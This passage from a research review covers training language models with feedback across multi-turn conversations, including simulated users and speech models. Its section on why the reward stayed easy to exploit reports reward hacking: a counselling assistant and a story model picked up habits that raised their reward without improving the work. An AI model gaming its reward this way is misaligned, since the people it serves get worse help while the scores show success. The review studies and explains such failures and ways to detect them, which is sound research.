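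Chen and colleagues got similar results by training only the final reply. They selected conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with the whole request in one message, and rewarded correct final answers. They added a smaller reward for replies that the original model would likely have given to that single message. With both rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on maths problems split across several messages rose from 64% to 86%, compared with 80% when only correct answers were rewarded.

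On the same four kinds of task, this model did 74% as well when requests came in pieces as when they were complete. The version that Li, Chen and colleagues had trained on full conversations did 76% as well, and the model without either kind of training did 55% as well. So a model can learn to recover from bad earlier replies without a reward for the whole conversation. Training the final reply also helped when users first gave wrong information and then corrected it. Declining to answer doesn't help in that case, because the first request looks complete.

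In Chen and colleagues' test, CollabLLM did no better than the original model on this kind of request, solving 43% of the maths problems compared with 44%. Asking questions may help less when users will supply the missing details anyway.

In most of these experiments, the user supplied the next piece regardless of what the model had just said, much as the callers' replies in DARPA's recordings were responses to the original system. The model therefore gained nothing by asking a good question. The rewards also depend only on the final answer, so a conversation counts as a full success even if the user has to read four useless attempts first.

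### Why the reward stayed easy to exploit

The counselling assistant that Baldo and colleagues trained on single replies learned habits that raised its reward without improving its counselling. Training on longer conversations might have prevented this, because a reward model given the assistant's earlier replies could penalize repeated phrases.

To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the assistant write up to four replies to a patient played by a language model. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation up to that point. The reward for a conversation with four replies was their mean score:

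Reward = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Much as before, performance on a separate counselling test rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Some of the same habits appeared too, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice of options.

Averaging the reply scores helps to explain why. If the reward model gave 0.2 extra points (an invented number) to any reply that offers two options, offering them in one reply out of four would raise the mean by 0.05, and offering them in every reply would raise it by 0.2. Repetition therefore raises the mean unless the reward model deducts enough points for it, and this one evidently didn't.

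The mean gives an early reply some credit for what follows, because every reply in the conversation receives the same reward. But nobody judged the conversation as a whole. The experiment shows that a model can still exploit its reward when it trains on its own conversations and the reward model takes them as input. It doesn't show what would happen if psychologists or patients rated complete conversations, though a patient who was offered two options four times in a row might well object.

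A reward model trained on ratings of whole conversations would still make mistakes that the assistant could learn to exploit. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked the known bad habits as worse, and the assistant learned mostly different bad habits. Some habits also can't be noticed in a single conversation. When the researchers trained a model to write stories, eventually almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", which wouldn't bother someone who read only one.

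Comparing many replies helped. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and described any suspicious habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Another model then deducted points from replies that showed that habit. With these penalties, performance on the counselling test stayed high in both single-reply and multi-turn training.

### Speech models trained with feedback

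Some current speech models, which take in a person's voice directly, also learn from feedback on multi-turn dialogue. The Chinese company StepFun described two of them in 2026.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* that speech models rewarded only for verifiably correct answers become terse and mechanical in long conversations. The researchers therefore added a reward model based on human preferences. It reads the dialogue so far and compares the speech model's next reply with a reference reply, sometimes using written criteria. They describe the preferences as judgements of entire interactions, but the training procedure scores one reply at a time.

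On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of memory and consistency in spoken conversations, Step-Audio-R1.5 scored 41.2, compared with 24.6 for its predecessor and 66.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had also trained it on examples of good multi-turn dialogue, so the feedback may not account for all of the improvement. The tests graded written answers, so they didn't measure whether the conversations felt less mechanical.

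*StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that talks with people in real time and was trained with a similar reward. The training data mixed dialogues with single requests, and the criteria included staying consistent with what the user had said earlier. In a human evaluation through a mobile app, the model scored 10 points higher than the next best system. But the report doesn't state how many people took part or what they rated, and it doesn't compare the model with a version that had no feedback training.

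### Simulated users and real ones

The table shows what each study rewarded and how it tested the results.

| Study | Trained on its own conversations? | What the reward was based on | Who played the user in tests | How the researchers measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Yes | The whole conversation | Language model | Language model's judgement; sale price |
| Li and colleagues, *MUSIC* | No, only selected replies | The conversation so far | Language model | Language model's judgement |
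| Wu and colleagues | Yes | The conversation, including simulated later turns | Language model; people | Task success; language model's judgement; participants' ratings |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, in batches | The final deal | Language model | Value and speed of the deal |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Yes | The final answer, or declining to give one | Prepared messages | Task success; language model's judgement of declining |
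| Chen and colleagues | Only the final reply | The final reply | Prepared messages; language model | Task success |
| Baldo and colleagues | Yes | The mean of the reply scores | Counselling benchmark | Language models' judgement |
| *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* | Not described | One reply in context | Speech benchmarks | Test scores |
| *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* | Not described | One reply in context | People; speech benchmarks | Human evaluation; test scores |

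Only Wu and colleagues clearly report how participants rated their own conversations. The people who tried StepAudio 2.5 may also have rated theirs, but the description of that evaluation is too brief to tell.

Simulated users can miss things that annoy real ones. One of Wu and colleagues' participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. A simulated user will usually just answer again, so the model's reward falls by little more than the small penalty for extra text. Simulated users also start with a definite goal, while someone writing a personal statement may only discover what they want to say during the conversation.

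Language models that judge conversations may share preferences that people don't have. Baldo and colleagues checked their single-reply results with judges from three developers, and performance peaked and then declined with all three. The decline is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but it could still reflect a bias common to all of them. The results for maths and programming are more dependable because they come from checking answers, but they measure task success rather than satisfaction.

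None of these studies trained a model on real users' ratings of whole conversations, and the ChatGPT ratings that OpenAI used in 2025 were for single replies. Jiang and colleagues' method could use ratings of whole conversations, since it needs only one result for each recorded conversation. A company could ask some users to rate the conversation when it ends and train the scoring model to predict those ratings. Predicting them would be the hard part, as Walker and colleagues found with the Athena chatbot.
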